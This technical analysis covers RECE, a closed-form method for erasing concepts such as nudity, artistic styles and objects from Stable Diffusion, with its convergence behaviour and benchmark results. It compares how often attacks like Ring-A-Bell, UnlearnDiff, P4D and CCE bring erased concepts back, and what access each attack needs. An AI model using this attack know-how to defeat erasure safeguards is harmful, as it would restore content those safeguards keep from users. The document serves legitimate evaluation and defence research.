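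It doesn't follow that a shorter embedding is safer. The proof leaves out the $\lambda_2$ term, and without it $U$ has no inverse at $c'=0$ unless the preserve list spans all 768 dimensions. Restoring $\lambda_2I$ fixes this, but the proof also ignores that the other factor, $\|U^{-1}\|_F^2$, depends on $c'$. Most importantly, the proof only gives an upper bound on the change, and the change itself can grow while the bound falls. In the two-dimensional example, with $\lambda_2$ restored, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.1 lowers the bound on $F$ from 5.3 million to 96, while the true $F$ rises from 1.1 to 3.5.

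The change in the weights can be computed exactly for the same example, without any bound:

| Search penalty $\lambda$ | Length of $c'$ | Share of the old output recovered along $c$ | Size of the weight change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.9 | 100% | 0.10 |
| 0.001 | 12.2 | 82% | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 31% | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 4.5% | 1.20 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.6% | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.008 | 0.08% | 0.08 |

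As the embedding gets shorter, the edit first grows by a factor of twelve and then shrinks. At $\lambda=0.1$ it also ruins the destination, whose output falls from $(0,1)$ to $(0.04,0.24)$. The edit grows and shrinks because of the factor $u'$, which, for an embedding that points in a fixed direction, is largest when $\|c'\|=\sqrt{\lambda_2}$, about 0.32 at Gong and colleagues' setting. Shortening an embedding therefore makes the edit larger until the embedding reaches this length, and smaller after that. A preserve list raises this threshold length in the directions it covers.

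The real model uses 768 dimensions instead of two, and it seems to behave better than this example. When Gong and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the weights changed less and ordinary pictures degraded less as $\lambda$ rose. This result is the main evidence for the penalty.

### The algorithm, step by step

The user supplies the concepts to erase, their destinations, the concepts to preserve and a number of rounds $T$. RECE then proceeds as follows.

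1. Compute the text embeddings of all these concepts and store a copy of the original 32 key and value matrices.
2. Erase the listed concepts with one ordinary UCE edit.
3. Start an empty list $E'$. For each concept, run the penalised search against the latest weights and add the resulting $c'$ to $E'$.
4. Run the UCE edit on the latest weights, with the embeddings in $E'$ as the things to erase and the same destinations and preserve list as before.
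5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until $T$ rounds are complete, then put the final matrices into the U-Net.

Each round derives one embedding per concept, and the search always targets the original concept embedding $c$, not the $c'$ from an earlier round. The loop doesn't check whether the concept is gone, so the user has to choose the number of rounds $T$.

The list $E'$ also starts empty each time, so only the general penalty on changing the weights protects earlier erasures from later edits. Gandikota and colleagues faced a similar problem in their procedure for reducing gender and racial bias, which also edits the current weights repeatedly. Once a profession reached the desired balance, they moved it to the preserve list to protect it from the remaining edits.

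Gong and colleagues set $\lambda$ according to how hard the concept is to erase. They use 0.1 for nudity and other unsafe content, and 0.001 for artistic styles. Among object classes, they use 0.001 for churches and garbage trucks, which UCE is least effective at erasing, and 0.1 for golf balls, parachutes and English springer spaniels. For five other classes, UCE alone had brought a classifier's accuracy to zero, so they skipped the extra rounds.

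### How the edits compound

Because each edit starts from the last round's weights, the factors multiply. After $n$ edits,

$$W_n=W^{\text{old}}M_1M_2\cdots M_n,\qquad M_k=I+\text{(a matrix of low rank)}.$$

Each edit adds at most one rank per erased embedding, so the total change to any key or value matrix has rank at most the number of edits times the number of embeddings erased per edit. Erasing nudity with the UCE edit and three rounds changes each matrix by a rank of at most 4, out of a possible 768. For the eleven unsafe concepts that Gong and colleagues erased together, with the UCE edit and two rounds, the limit is 33.

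Without the penalty, the edit for a single concept would never exceed rank 2, however many rounds were run, because all the raw derived embeddings lie in the plane that contains $c$ and $c^*$. The penalty pushes $c'$ out of that plane, so later edits can reach new directions. The search also returns one $c'$ for all layers together, so a model edited with RECE, like one edited with UCE, is still the original U-Net with a single matrix in front of it.

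Low rank is no guarantee of little damage, since each factor moves every embedding that overlaps with its $u$. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*, worked out how the side effects add up when erasure requests arrive one after another. They write each edit for one concept as $\Delta_i=\alpha_i\beta_i^{\top}$, where $\beta_i$ determines how strongly an embedding triggers the edit and $\alpha_i$ is the direction in which the edit pushes the output. For an unrelated embedding $x$, the squared size of the accumulated change is

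$$\Big\|\sum_i\Delta_ix\Big\|^2=\sum_{i,j}(x\cdot\beta_i)(\alpha_i\cdot\alpha_j)(\beta_j\cdot x).$$

The squared change from $N$ edits is a sum of $N$ terms that each involve a single edit and $N(N-1)$ terms that each involve two different edits. If the edits push in unrelated directions, the mixed terms largely disappear and the squared change grows in proportion to $N$, but it can grow with $N^2$ if they push the same way. RECE's rounds share a destination by design, and edits that share a destination tend to push the same way. Any prompt that overlaps with the destination can trigger all of them.

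Wu and colleagues erased 100 celebrities in sequence, redirecting each to "person" and running one RECE round per request. On 1,000 everyday captions, the edited model's pictures collapsed into black or noise, with an FID of 616.5 against the unedited model's pictures. Plain UCE edits applied in the same sequence also collapsed, with an FID of 241.4, so the extra RECE rounds made an existing problem worse. Erasing 100 different people is a far harsher test than running a few rounds on one concept.

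Doing the same number of erasures in one solve does much less damage than doing them one at a time. When Gandikota and colleagues removed 100 artists at once while preserving 900 others, the CLIP score on everyday captions fell from 31.32 to 30.08. When Wu and colleagues removed 100 styles one at a time with UCE, their score fell from 26.52 to 13.97. The experiments used different captions and preserve lists, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

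To address the drifting destination, they keep its output fixed during every edit and, where needed, steer new edits away from the directions of earlier ones. With SPEED, another closed-form eraser, as the baseline, fixing the destination's output alone cut the FID in the celebrity test from 107.2 to 48.6, and also steering the edits lowered it to 46.2.

RECE could adopt the part of this that takes less compute by putting $c^*$ on the preserve list. In the example where $c\cdot c^*=90$, preserving $c^*$ with $\lambda_1=0.1$ reduces the destination's drift from 90 percent of the distance to under 5 percent, and the UCE edit still moves the concept 99.5 percent of the way. Wu and colleagues did not try this on RECE, so its effect on the derived embeddings is untested.

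### What it costs

RECE changes the same small share of the U-Net as UCE, however many rounds it runs. It takes 3.4 seconds on an RTX 3090, which is almost three times as long as the single UCE edit but about a thousandth of the hour that ESD, a widely used fine-tuning method, needs on the same card. Each round adds two matrix inversions, regardless of how many concepts are on the list.

These times don't include the time spent choosing $T$. Gong and colleagues chose the released versions by their validation performance, according to Hugging Face's *Model zoo of Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, and validating an image generator means generating images. Doing that thoroughly takes far longer than 3.4 seconds, though tuning a fine-tuning method also requires validation, on top of the training.

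The two closed-form methods differ more in memory use. On the later and larger Stable Diffusion XL, Novello and Tonello measured peak graphics memory of 16 GB for RECE and 8 GB for UCE. RECE's search needs the original matrices as well as the edited ones, which probably explains much of the gap.

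## How many rounds are needed, and does the search converge?

RECE has no automatic stopping rule, so the user has to choose the number of rounds. Computing time gives little reason to choose a small number. In the conference version of their paper, Gong and colleagues specify that their 3.4-second timing covers five rounds, or under half a second for each round after the UCE edit. The damage that each edit can do to ordinary images is what limits the number of rounds, so the user needs to know when further rounds stop helping.

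### Five rounds on nudity

Gong and colleagues examined this for nudity over five rounds. In each round, they had the current model generate an image from the derived embedding after the search and before the edit. The embeddings from the first three rounds produced naked bodies, but those from the last two did not. (The paper calls rounds epochs and counts them from zero, so its "epoch 2" is the third round.) They kept the weights from after the third edit.

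Each image shows what survived the edits made before that round. For round one, that was the UCE edit alone, and for round four, it was the UCE edit and three more. The fourth search was the first to find nothing, so three rounds were needed.

Gong and colleagues also warn that erasing the "not so nude" embeddings of rounds four and five would harm normal image generation, which they call "an unworthy trade-off". They give no scores for the model after four or five edits, so the size of the harm is unknown. The warning is still plausible, because an embedding that no longer encodes nudity encodes something else, and the edit would redirect that other content to the empty prompt.

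This is weak evidence that three is the right number of rounds. The figure shows one image per round, and Gong and colleagues report no detector scores for these images. Another random seed might have produced a naked figure in round four, or none in round three. Counting body parts in images generated from the I2P prompts after every round would have been a much better test, but they report that count only for the finished model.

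### Settings for other concepts

The paper gives five rounds for inappropriate concepts and ten for artistic styles. ChaoGong, the Hugging Face account that publishes the method's weights, later listed far fewer rounds and noted that some settings had changed since the paper.

| Concept | Search penalty $\lambda$ | Rounds in the paper | Rounds in the released weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 0.1 | 5 | 3 |
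| Eleven unsafe concepts together | 0.1 | 5 | 2 |
| Artistic styles | 0.001 | 10 | 1 |
| Churches, garbage trucks | 0.001 | not stated | 1 |
| English springers, golf balls, parachutes | 0.1 | not stated | 1 |
| Five classes that UCE alone brought to zero accuracy | none | 0 | 0 |

The file names on ChaoGong's *RECE* page match the last column. The nudity file has the suffix "ep2", the unsafe-concepts file has "ep1", and every style and object file has "ep0". The numbering again starts at zero.

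Five and ten may be the numbers of rounds that Gong and colleagues ran before choosing the best one. This would fit the nudity experiment, where they ran five and kept three, and their choice of released weights by validation performance. For styles, it would mean that the nine rounds after the first brought no improvement worth keeping. However, nobody has published those validation scores, and Gong and colleagues say what they measured only for objects, where it was accuracy on the erased class and on the other classes.

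For objects, they did not insist on complete removal. One round lowered a classifier's accuracy from 8.4 to 2.0 percent on churches and from 1.4 to 0.9 percent on parachutes, and they stopped there. For garbage trucks, one round lowered accuracy from 14.8 percent to zero, but accuracy on the other classes fell from 78.7 to 65.4 percent. Side effects that large probably explain why they were reluctant to run a second round.

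### Three meanings of convergence

In the nudity experiment, the search stopped finding embeddings that produced naked bodies. Convergence could mean this or either of two other states, and a model can reach one without reaching the others.

- The weights settle. Each edit changes the matrices less than the one before, and the matrices approach fixed values. Shrinking edits are not quite enough for this. If edits of size 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on all push the same way, their total grows without limit.
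- The search comes up empty. Images generated from the newest derived embedding no longer show the concept.
- No regenerating embedding is left. No input at all makes the model draw the concept, whether or not RECE's own search would find it.

A developer who releases a model's weights would like a guarantee that no embedding can regenerate the erased concept. RECE practically never achieves this strictly. Almost every edit is invertible, and so is any product of invertible edits, so some embedding still reproduces the concept's old keys and values exactly after any number of rounds. The rounds can still change how extreme that embedding has to be.

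### A one-dimensional example

The smallest possible case shows how the weights can seem to settle and the search can come up empty while the way back stays open. It is an illustration, not a measurement from Stable Diffusion. Let an embedding be a single number and let the layer have a single weight $w$, which starts at 1. The concept is $c=1$, the destination is $c^*=0$, the preserve list is empty, and $\lambda=\lambda_2=0.1$. The UCE edit leaves $w=0.1/1.1\approx0.091$. Each round then consists of one search and one edit:

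$$c'=\frac{w}{w^2+\lambda},\qquad w_{\text{next}}=w\,\frac{\lambda_2}{c'^2+\lambda_2}.$$

The weight began at 1 and the concept's embedding is 1, so $w$ is also the share of the concept's output that remains. The embedding $1/w$ restores the original output exactly.

| Edit | Embedding it erases | Old output that this embedding recovers | Share surviving after the edit | Exact regenerating embedding after the edit |
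|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 1 | 100% | 0.091 | 11 |
| Round 1 | 0.84 | 7.6% | 0.0113 | 89 |
| Round 2 | 0.113 | 0.13% | 0.0100 | 100 |
| Round 3 | 0.100 | 0.10% | 0.0091 | 110 |

The first round removes most of what UCE left, and the next two each remove only about a tenth of the remainder. The weight changes by 0.08 in round one, 0.0013 in round two and 0.0009 in round three, so it appears to have settled. The search also finds almost nothing from round two onwards, yet an embedding 110 times as long as the original still fully restores the concept.

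The search penalty causes the stall. Once $w$ is small, the search returns roughly $w/\lambda$, an embedding in proportion to what is left of the concept, because the penalty makes it too expensive to amplify a small remainder a hundredfold. Erasing such a short embedding hardly changes the weight. Putting $c'\approx w/\lambda$ into the edit gives, after a large number of rounds $n$,

$$w\approx\lambda\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_2}{2n}}\approx\frac{0.022}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

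The surviving share tends to zero, but halving it takes four times as many rounds each time. After 100 rounds it is still about 0.0022, and an embedding of length about 450 brings the concept back.

The same formulas suggest that the number of rounds means little unless $\lambda$ is also given. With $\lambda=0.001$, the setting for artistic styles, a single round reduces the surviving share from 0.091 to 0.00009. With $\lambda=0.1$, the setting for nudity, reaching the same level would take more than 50,000 rounds. Using one round for styles and three for nudity therefore does not show that nudity is three times as hard to erase. The real model behaves less regularly than the example. When Gong and colleagues raised $\lambda$ in steps from 0 to 1, the number of exposed body parts on I2P did not rise steadily, which they found counterintuitive.

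### Regenerating embeddings in the real model

After RECE, Stable Diffusion still has embeddings that bring back the erased concept, and gradient descent can find them. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* reports tests with Circumventing Concept Erasure (CCE), an attack that optimises a free embedding instead of searching for words. After RECE erased nudity, CCE succeeded 46.79 percent of the time, compared with 71.23 percent after UCE and 84.85 percent on the unedited model. After RECE erased Van Gogh's style, it succeeded 55.30 percent of the time. For garbage trucks, it succeeded 92.74 percent of the time, about the same as the 92.10 percent after UCE alone.

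For nudity, then, the extra rounds made regenerating embeddings harder to find but did not eliminate them. CCE is a harsh test, because an optimised embedding might assemble a concept from parts the model retains. But it clearly shows that other searches can succeed when the closed-form search finds nothing.

### Whether the weights settle

In one special case, a short argument shows that the edits must shrink. Suppose that the destination is the zero vector and that the preserve list is empty. Each edit then multiplies every key and value matrix by

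$$S=\lambda_2\left(\lambda_2I+\sum c'c'^{\top}\right)^{-1},$$

where the sum runs over the embeddings erased in that round. This matrix is symmetric, and its eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1. For any such $S$,

$$\|W\|_F^2-\|WS\|_F^2\;\ge\;\|W-WS\|_F^2.$$

Each edit reduces the squared Frobenius norm of the matrix by at least the squared norm of the edit. The matrix's squared norm can't fall below zero, so the squared norms of all the edits add up to at most $\|W^{\text{old}}\|_F^2$. The edits must therefore shrink towards zero, whatever embeddings the search returns. With a fixed preserve list, the same argument holds under a different norm.

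For nudity, though, the destination is the empty prompt, whose embedding is not zero. An edit towards a nonzero destination can add to a matrix as well as subtract from it, so the argument fails. The two-dimensional example from the previous sections, with concept $(1,0)$, destination $(0,1)$ and $\lambda=\lambda_2=0.1$, shows what can happen instead.

| Round | Length of $c'$ | Old output recovered along $c$ | Size of the weight change | Output for the destination after the edit |
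|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 4.5% | 1.20 | (0.04, 0.24) |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.9% | 0.33 | (0.08, 0.56) |
| 3 | 0.59 | 3.7% | 0.70 | (0.13, 1.24) |
| 4 | 0.79 | 6.9% | 1.30 | (0.18, 2.29) |
| 5 | 0.69 | 5.4% | 2.68 | (0.24, 3.33) |

The search recovers at most 7 percent of the concept in each round, but the edits still grow from the second round on. By the fifth round, the output for the destination should still be $(0,1)$ but is more than three times that length.

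The cause is that each edit also moves the destination's output, and the next edit aims at the new position. In 768 dimensions there is more room to keep $c'$ and the destination apart, and Stable Diffusion evidently tolerated three rounds. But the example shows that RECE's weights do not always settle, and it suggests a second reason for Gong and colleagues' warning. Later rounds may do harm because the destination has moved, as well as because the search finds nothing useful to erase.

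The closest test to a long run of RECE on a real model is the celebrity test by Wu and colleagues, in which damage to unrelated pictures grew as the number of erasures rose from 10 to 100. This shows that nothing in the method makes the weights settle as edits continue. But the edits targeted different people, so the test can't show what a hundred rounds on one concept would do.

### What a proof would need

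Gong and colleagues' proofs of the search formula and Theorem 1 each cover a single step, not the sequence of steps.

Proofs that an alternating procedure converges usually rely on one quantity that every step lowers, such as a function that both steps minimise. RECE's two steps work against each other, because the search minimises the mismatch with the old outputs and the edit then increases it. This is more like a game in which two players take turns responding to each other, and such sequences can cycle or diverge.

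Each edit solves a convex problem with a penalty for moving away from the current weights. By a standard result in optimisation, repeating such a step on one fixed convex function converges to a minimum, if one exists. Novello and Tonello's proof that their iterative solver converges also relies on a fixed convex objective. In RECE, however, the function changes every round because the derived embedding and the target output are both new.

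A full proof would have two parts. It would first have to state conditions on the embeddings and on $\lambda$, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ under which the sizes of the edits have a finite total, so that the weights settle. It would then have to show that the settled model resists every embedding up to some length $R$:

$$\min_{\|x\|\le R}\;\sum_i\|W_ix-W_i^{\text{old}}c\|^2\;\ge\;\varepsilon\quad\text{for some }\varepsilon>0.$$

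The limit on length is necessary because an exact regenerating embedding almost always exists. A sensible $R$ would be at least the length of the longest embedding the text encoder outputs. The share of the old output that the best embedding within this limit recovers is also a fairer measure of progress than whether any regenerating embedding remains. In the one-dimensional example with $R=10$, this share falls from 91 percent after the UCE edit to 9 percent after three rounds, even though an exact regenerating embedding still exists after every round.

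Even this would only prove convergence for keys and values. To cover images, the proof would also have to show that a mismatch of at least $\varepsilon$ is enough to keep a naked figure out of the image, which means tracking the error through the softmax and 50 denoising steps. No paper up to December 2026 appears to prove either part for RECE's alternating scheme.

Keeping a record of what has been erased makes it easier to show that a method stops. PARSE, the method in *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, stores a list of deleted directions and adds only those not yet covered. The space has a finite number of dimensions, so the list can't grow forever and the edits must end, though this doesn't guarantee that the concept is gone. RECE keeps no such list, and a later edit can partly undo an earlier one.

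### Deciding when to stop

The nudity experiment suggests a stopping rule that a program could apply. After each search, the program would generate images from the derived embedding with several random seeds, run a detector on them, and stop before the edit if none shows the concept. This would repeat Gong and colleagues' procedure with more images and a measurable threshold. The rule needs a reliable detector for each concept. Such detectors exist for nudity and common objects but are harder to find for the style of a little-known painter.

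A rule like this is only as reliable as the search it uses. The penalty alone can make the search find nothing, as in the one-dimensional example, so a developer would do better to check with a different, stronger search than the one inside the loop. A looser rule is to track how much each search adds. PARSE skips a new embedding when too little of it lies outside the directions already erased.

The quality of each search may matter as much as the number of rounds. Yin and colleagues report that gradient searches find better embeddings when they use more samples, and that erasing these embeddings removes the concept more completely and makes the model more resistant to attacks. A closed-form search uses no samples, so the nearest equivalent is to reduce $\lambda$. This lets the search return a closer match, but it did more damage to ordinary pictures in Gong and colleagues' tests.

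*To Erase, or Not to Erase* comes closest to a replication that varies the number of rounds. In its experiments on several erasure methods, attack success fell consistently as the number of search rounds rose. In PARSE, the size of each newly found direction levelled off within a few rounds, and the implementation never runs more than five. This suggests that a few rounds give most of the benefit. However, these searches use gradient descent, and PARSE's edits delete directions instead of redirecting them, so the result does not carry over directly to RECE's formulas.

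Gong and colleagues' five images appear to be the only test of how the results of RECE, as published, change from round to round. Wu and colleagues, Novello and Tonello, and *To Erase, or Not to Erase* all include RECE as a baseline, but each reports it at a single setting.

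## How well does the concept stay removed?

Comparisons that test RECE at a single setting are still the best evidence of how the finished model behaves. For typed prompts, RECE removes concepts much more thoroughly than a single UCE edit. Against an attacker who has the edited weights, RECE's extra rounds of editing help much less, and they don't appear to help at all when the removed concept is garbage trucks.

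### Nudity from ordinary prompts

Gong and colleagues generated one image for each of the 4,703 I2P prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and counted the exposed body parts that NudeNet detected at a threshold of 0.6.

| Body part | Unedited | After UCE | After RECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female breasts | 183 | 31 | 8 |
| Female genitals | 21 | 6 | 0 |
| Male breasts | 46 | 19 | 6 |
| Male genitals | 10 | 8 | 4 |
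| Buttocks | 44 | 11 | 0 |
| Feet, bellies and armpits | 342 | 111 | 48 |
| Total | 646 | 186 | 66 |

Nearly three quarters of the detections that remain after RECE are feet, bellies and armpits, which people in ordinary clothes also show. Detections of breasts, genitals and buttocks fell from 304 to 75 after UCE and to 18 after RECE, so the extra rounds removed about three quarters of those that UCE had left.

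RECE had the lowest total of the methods compared. Concept Ablation, which fine-tunes the whole U-Net, came second with 95. Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose developers filtered the training data instead of editing the model, still produced 485.

### Male nudity

Both edits remove female nudity more thoroughly than male nudity. Counting only breasts and genitals, UCE left 18 percent of the female body parts and 48 percent of the male ones, while RECE left 4 percent and 18 percent. After RECE, the images contained more male parts (10) than female parts (8), although the unedited model's images had contained 204 female parts and 56 male ones.

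Gong and colleagues attribute this to the female bias of the word "nudity". Every search starts from that word, so the later rounds mostly erase female nudity again.

Concept Ablation fits this account, since it left 7 female parts and 19 male ones. But Selective Amnesia, another fine-tuning method, left 48 female parts and only 4 male ones, so the biased word can't be the whole explanation.

If this explanation is right, adding a phrase such as "nude man" to the list of concepts to erase should narrow the gap. Gong and colleagues do not report testing this. They say only that further progress requires awareness of the biases inside the model. The male counts are also so small that a few images could change the ratio.

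### Other unsafe content, objects and styles

In a wider test, Gong and colleagues erased eleven concepts together, including hate, violence, suicide and blood. They scored the I2P images with Q16, a general classifier for inappropriate images. It flagged 35.6 percent of the unedited model's images, 15.6 percent after UCE and 8.5 percent after RECE.

The share of flagged images fell most for sexual prompts, from 54.5 percent to 16.2 percent after UCE and 8.6 percent after RECE. Violence was the hardest category to suppress, and Q16 still flagged 14.2 percent of its images after RECE, down from 40.1 percent. The rate for illegal activity fell from 19.4 to 6.1 percent, although it is not one of the eleven erased concepts. It may overlap with violence and harm, or the edits may have changed those images in ways that have little to do with erasure.

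UCE already erased objects well, so RECE had little left to remove. Gong and colleagues erased each of the ten classes in Imagenette, a small subset of the ImageNet photo collection, and generated 500 images per class. A classifier recognised the erased object in 78.2 percent of images from the unedited model, 2.6 percent after UCE and 0.3 percent after RECE. Churches and garbage trucks account for more than 90 percent of the difference between the two methods.

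The UCE figure varies between papers. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, ran UCE on the same ten classes and base model, and their classifier still recognised the erased object 11.2 percent of the time. Most of the difference comes from golf balls, which it recognised in 68.5 percent of images, compared with 0.8 percent for Gong and colleagues. Details such as the preserve list may explain this. The difference between the two papers' averages is larger than the change from RECE's extra round.

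Artistic styles are harder to score. Gong and colleagues used LPIPS, a measure of perceptual distance, to compare each edited model's pictures with the original model's. For Van Gogh, the distance was 0.25 after UCE and 0.31 after RECE. For Kelly McKernan, a contemporary artist, it was 0.25 and 0.29. RECE also changed other artists' styles slightly more than UCE did. When they subtracted that unwanted change, RECE still scored best of the methods compared, followed by UCE.

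LPIPS measures how much an image changed, but an image can change a lot and still look like a Van Gogh. A style classifier tests more directly whether the style is gone. In the July 2026 experiments in *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, a classifier recognised Van Gogh's style in 76.0 percent of the unedited model's images, 65.0 percent after UCE and 17.9 percent after RECE. Yin and colleagues, using other prompts, found a similar drop for RECE, from 80 percent to 14 percent. By this measure UCE removed little of the style, although it ranked second on LPIPS.

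### Attacks on models with nudity erased

The attacks in these papers differ mainly in the access they require. Some use only prompts, which an attacker can write without seeing the edited model. UnlearnDiff and P4D need the edited model's weights, and P4D also needs an unedited model. The embedding attack CCE needs the weights and the ability to insert new embeddings.

The table gives the percentage of attempts that produced nudity. Novello and Tonello ran their tests in May 2026 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the other rows are for version 1.4.

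| Source | Test | Access needed | Unedited | UCE | RECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | Ring-A-Bell | Prompts only | 83.1 | 33.1 | 13.4 |
| | UnlearnDiff | Edited weights | not reported | 79.6 | 65.5 |
| | P4D | Edited weights and an unedited model | not reported | 80.3 | 64.8 |
| *To Erase, or Not to Erase* | Direct prompts | Prompts only | 65.2 | 23.4 | 5.7 |
| | Prompts for neighbouring concepts | Prompts only | 78.4 | 58.7 | 19.4 |
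| | Paraphrases | Prompts only | 80.1 | 60.5 | 18.1 |
| | Ring-A-Bell | Prompts only | 89.9 | 34.2 | 8.7 |
| | UnlearnDiff | Edited weights | 82.2 | 70.9 | 54.0 |
| | CCE | Edited weights, own embeddings | 84.9 | 71.2 | 46.8 |
| Novello and Tonello | I2P nudity prompts | Prompts only | 66.9 | 39.4 | 17.6 |
| | Ring-A-Bell | Prompts only | 98.2 | 65.3 | 17.9 |
| | MMA-Diffusion, explicit prompts | Prompts only | 55.3 | 46.0 | 15.8 |
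| | MMA-Diffusion, adversarial prompts | Prompts only | 71.6 | 61.9 | 20.9 |
| | MMA-Diffusion, adversarial prompts with non-words removed | Prompts only | 60.1 | 50.3 | 13.7 |

RECE beats UCE in every row, but by a wider margin in the tests that need only prompts, where RECE's rate is 55 to 76 percent lower than UCE's. In the tests that need the edited weights, it is only 18 to 34 percent lower. The pattern holds in both papers that ran both kinds of test.

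The main argument for editing weights is that a safety filter fails once the model's files are public. But RECE's advantage is largest when users can only type prompts, and in that case a company could run a filter. With the files, a determined attacker can use UnlearnDiff or CCE, which still succeed about half the time or more. Most people who download a model are not determined attackers, though, and the prompt-only rows are a better guide for them.

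Yin and colleagues report that, without an attack, the RECE-edited model produced nudity 15.5 percent of the time on the same kind of prompts Gong and colleagues used in their attack tests, compared with 92.3 percent for the unedited model. The UnlearnDiff attack raises RECE's rate to 65.5 percent. Yin and colleagues' attack figures for RECE on nudity match the original paper's exactly because they reused published results wherever the set-up was the same, so the figures are not independent confirmation.

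RECE led on average in Gong and colleagues' test because of its result on Ring-A-Bell. Concept Ablation tied with it on UnlearnDiff and did better on P4D, at 60.6 percent.

### Why the same method gets different scores

Gong and colleagues report that Ring-A-Bell succeeded against UCE 33.1 percent of the time, *To Erase, or Not to Erase* reports 34.2 percent, and Novello and Tonello report 65.3 percent. These figures aren't directly comparable, because Gong and colleagues wrote their own version of the attack before the original code was public, while Novello and Tonello used a set of 285 ready-made prompts. Novello and Tonello also set a stricter detection threshold (0.6 instead of 0.45), which should have lowered their figure, so the prompts probably account for most of the gap.

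The choice of prompts matters just as much without an attack. RECE's images for all 4,703 I2P prompts contained 66 nude body parts, so at most 1.4 percent of the images showed one. Novello and Tonello found nudity in 17.6 percent of RECE's images for 142 I2P prompts about nudity. Most of the 4,703 prompts aren't about nudity, while Gong and colleagues' attack set contains only prompts with a NudeNet score above 0.75. They give its size as 143, but their percentages work out to whole numbers of images only if it is 142, as Yin and colleagues report.

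The measures differ for objects too. Liu and Zhang use a ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet, as do Yin and colleagues, who count only its top guess. If the model draws a garbage truck and the classifier's top guess is a moving van, the image counts as a successful erasure. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) instead uses GroundingDINO, a detector that looks for a named object anywhere in the picture. After a UCE edit, it found the erased object in 18.5 percent of images from plain prompts, compared with 96.1 percent before. Gong and colleagues report only 2.6 percent for UCE, but the classes also differ, since *M-ErasureBench* uses broad ones such as "bird" and "ship".

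Recovery rates are safe to compare only between methods in the same row of the same paper's table. Even then, a rate based on one image per prompt understates how often a patient user can bring the concept back, because anyone can rerun the prompt with a new random seed.

### Attacks on styles and objects

*To Erase, or Not to Erase* also tested one style and one object.

| Concept | Test | Unedited | UCE | RECE |
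|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | Direct prompts | 76.0 | 65.0 | 17.9 |
| | UnlearnDiff | 83.0 | 89.9 | 64.5 |
| | CCE | 65.5 | 76.6 | 55.3 |
| Garbage truck | Direct prompts | 96.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | UnlearnDiff | 92.0 | 16.8 | 27.1 |
| | CCE | 97.1 | 92.1 | 92.7 |

Both edits stop the model from drawing a garbage truck when prompted for one. However, CCE brings the concept back after either edit, and UnlearnDiff succeeded more often after RECE than after UCE alone.

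The 10-point gap between UCE and RECE on garbage trucks may not be reliable. Attacks on Van Gogh's style succeeded 7 to 11 points more often after the UCE edit than on the unedited model. An edit meant to remove a style is unlikely to make it much easier to produce, so gaps of this size may be partly noise. Yin and colleagues also measured a lower rate for RECE on garbage trucks, 12 percent, although they didn't test UCE. The gap could still be real, because a later edit can partly undo an earlier one.

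The appendix of *To Erase, or Not to Erase* lists results for two more concepts, Monet and parachutes. Wherever the tests overlap, its figures for UCE and RECE are identical to those for Van Gogh and garbage trucks, so they are probably the same experiments under different labels. The appendix also tests prompts for neighbouring concepts. In the table labelled "parachute", these prompts brought the object back 41.3 percent of the time after UCE and 24.5 percent after RECE, so RECE again did better when the attacker had only prompts.

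Yin and colleagues tested RECE on more objects, with 50 prompts for each concept. One image is therefore worth 2 percentage points.

| Concept erased with RECE | Plain prompts | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | UnlearnDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | 14 | 20 | 64 | 64 |
| Church | 4 | 0 | 46 | 54 |
| Parachute | 2 | 4 | 26 | 40 |
| Garbage truck | 0 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Tench (a fish) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 10 |

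After erasure, plain prompts almost never produce churches or parachutes, but the UnlearnDiff attack still brings them back about half the time. Plain-prompt accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well an erasure will resist attack. The tench row may show results for UCE alone, because Gong and colleagues skipped the extra rounds for tench and four other classes, and Yin and colleagues may have used the same settings.

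Weng and colleagues measured how much learned embeddings depend on the attacker's access to the edited model, testing UCE but not RECE. Embeddings learned on the edited model brought objects back in 90.4 percent of images. Embeddings learned on the unedited model did so in only 35.7 percent, about as often as Ring-A-Bell prompts (36.9 percent). UCE changes which inputs produce the concept, so an attacker who can't see the edited weights usually picks the wrong ones.

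### Why the closed-form search may miss what other searches find

No experiment isolates why RECE leaves embeddings that gradient attacks can find, so the explanations below are inferences from how the searches work and from the pattern of results.

RECE searches for an embedding that restores the original effect of the concept's name, while a gradient attack can use any input that makes the model draw the concept. These goals may be very different for garbage trucks, because other embeddings may produce the truck without resembling the name.

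The edits also cover few directions (at most 2 out of 768 after a single round), and CCE can use all the others. If CCE's learned embedding is used as a new word in a prompt, it could also change the embeddings of many other tokens, while each RECE search yields a single vector.

The linear formula can't be the only reason a removed concept comes back, however. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* reports that, on nudity, the CCE attack succeeded 84.0 percent of the time against RACE and 67.7 percent against AdvUnlearn, two erasure methods that search by gradient descent, compared with 46.8 percent against RECE. RECE did worse than both against the UnlearnDiff attack, which succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against RECE, 32.2 percent against RACE and 5.4 percent against AdvUnlearn.

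An erasure method is probably more resistant to attacks that resemble its own search. According to Yin and colleagues, RACE, AdvUnlearn and UnlearnDiff all optimise the same kind of noise-prediction objective. PARSE searches by textual inversion, much as CCE does, and it kept CCE's success rate below 10 percent on all three concepts. RECE's search doesn't closely resemble any of these attacks, but it produces free embeddings, as CCE does, which may be why RECE did better against CCE than against UnlearnDiff on nudity.

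Yin and colleagues come closest to a controlled test of search quality. When they removed the part of their gradient search that keeps each embedding close to the concept's meaning and changed nothing else, UnlearnDiff's success rate on nudity rose from 12.7 to 73.9 percent. Their method trains the text encoder instead of editing key and value matrices, so the effect may differ in size for RECE. They acknowledge that their full method remains vulnerable to CCE, so a better search helps only against some attacks.

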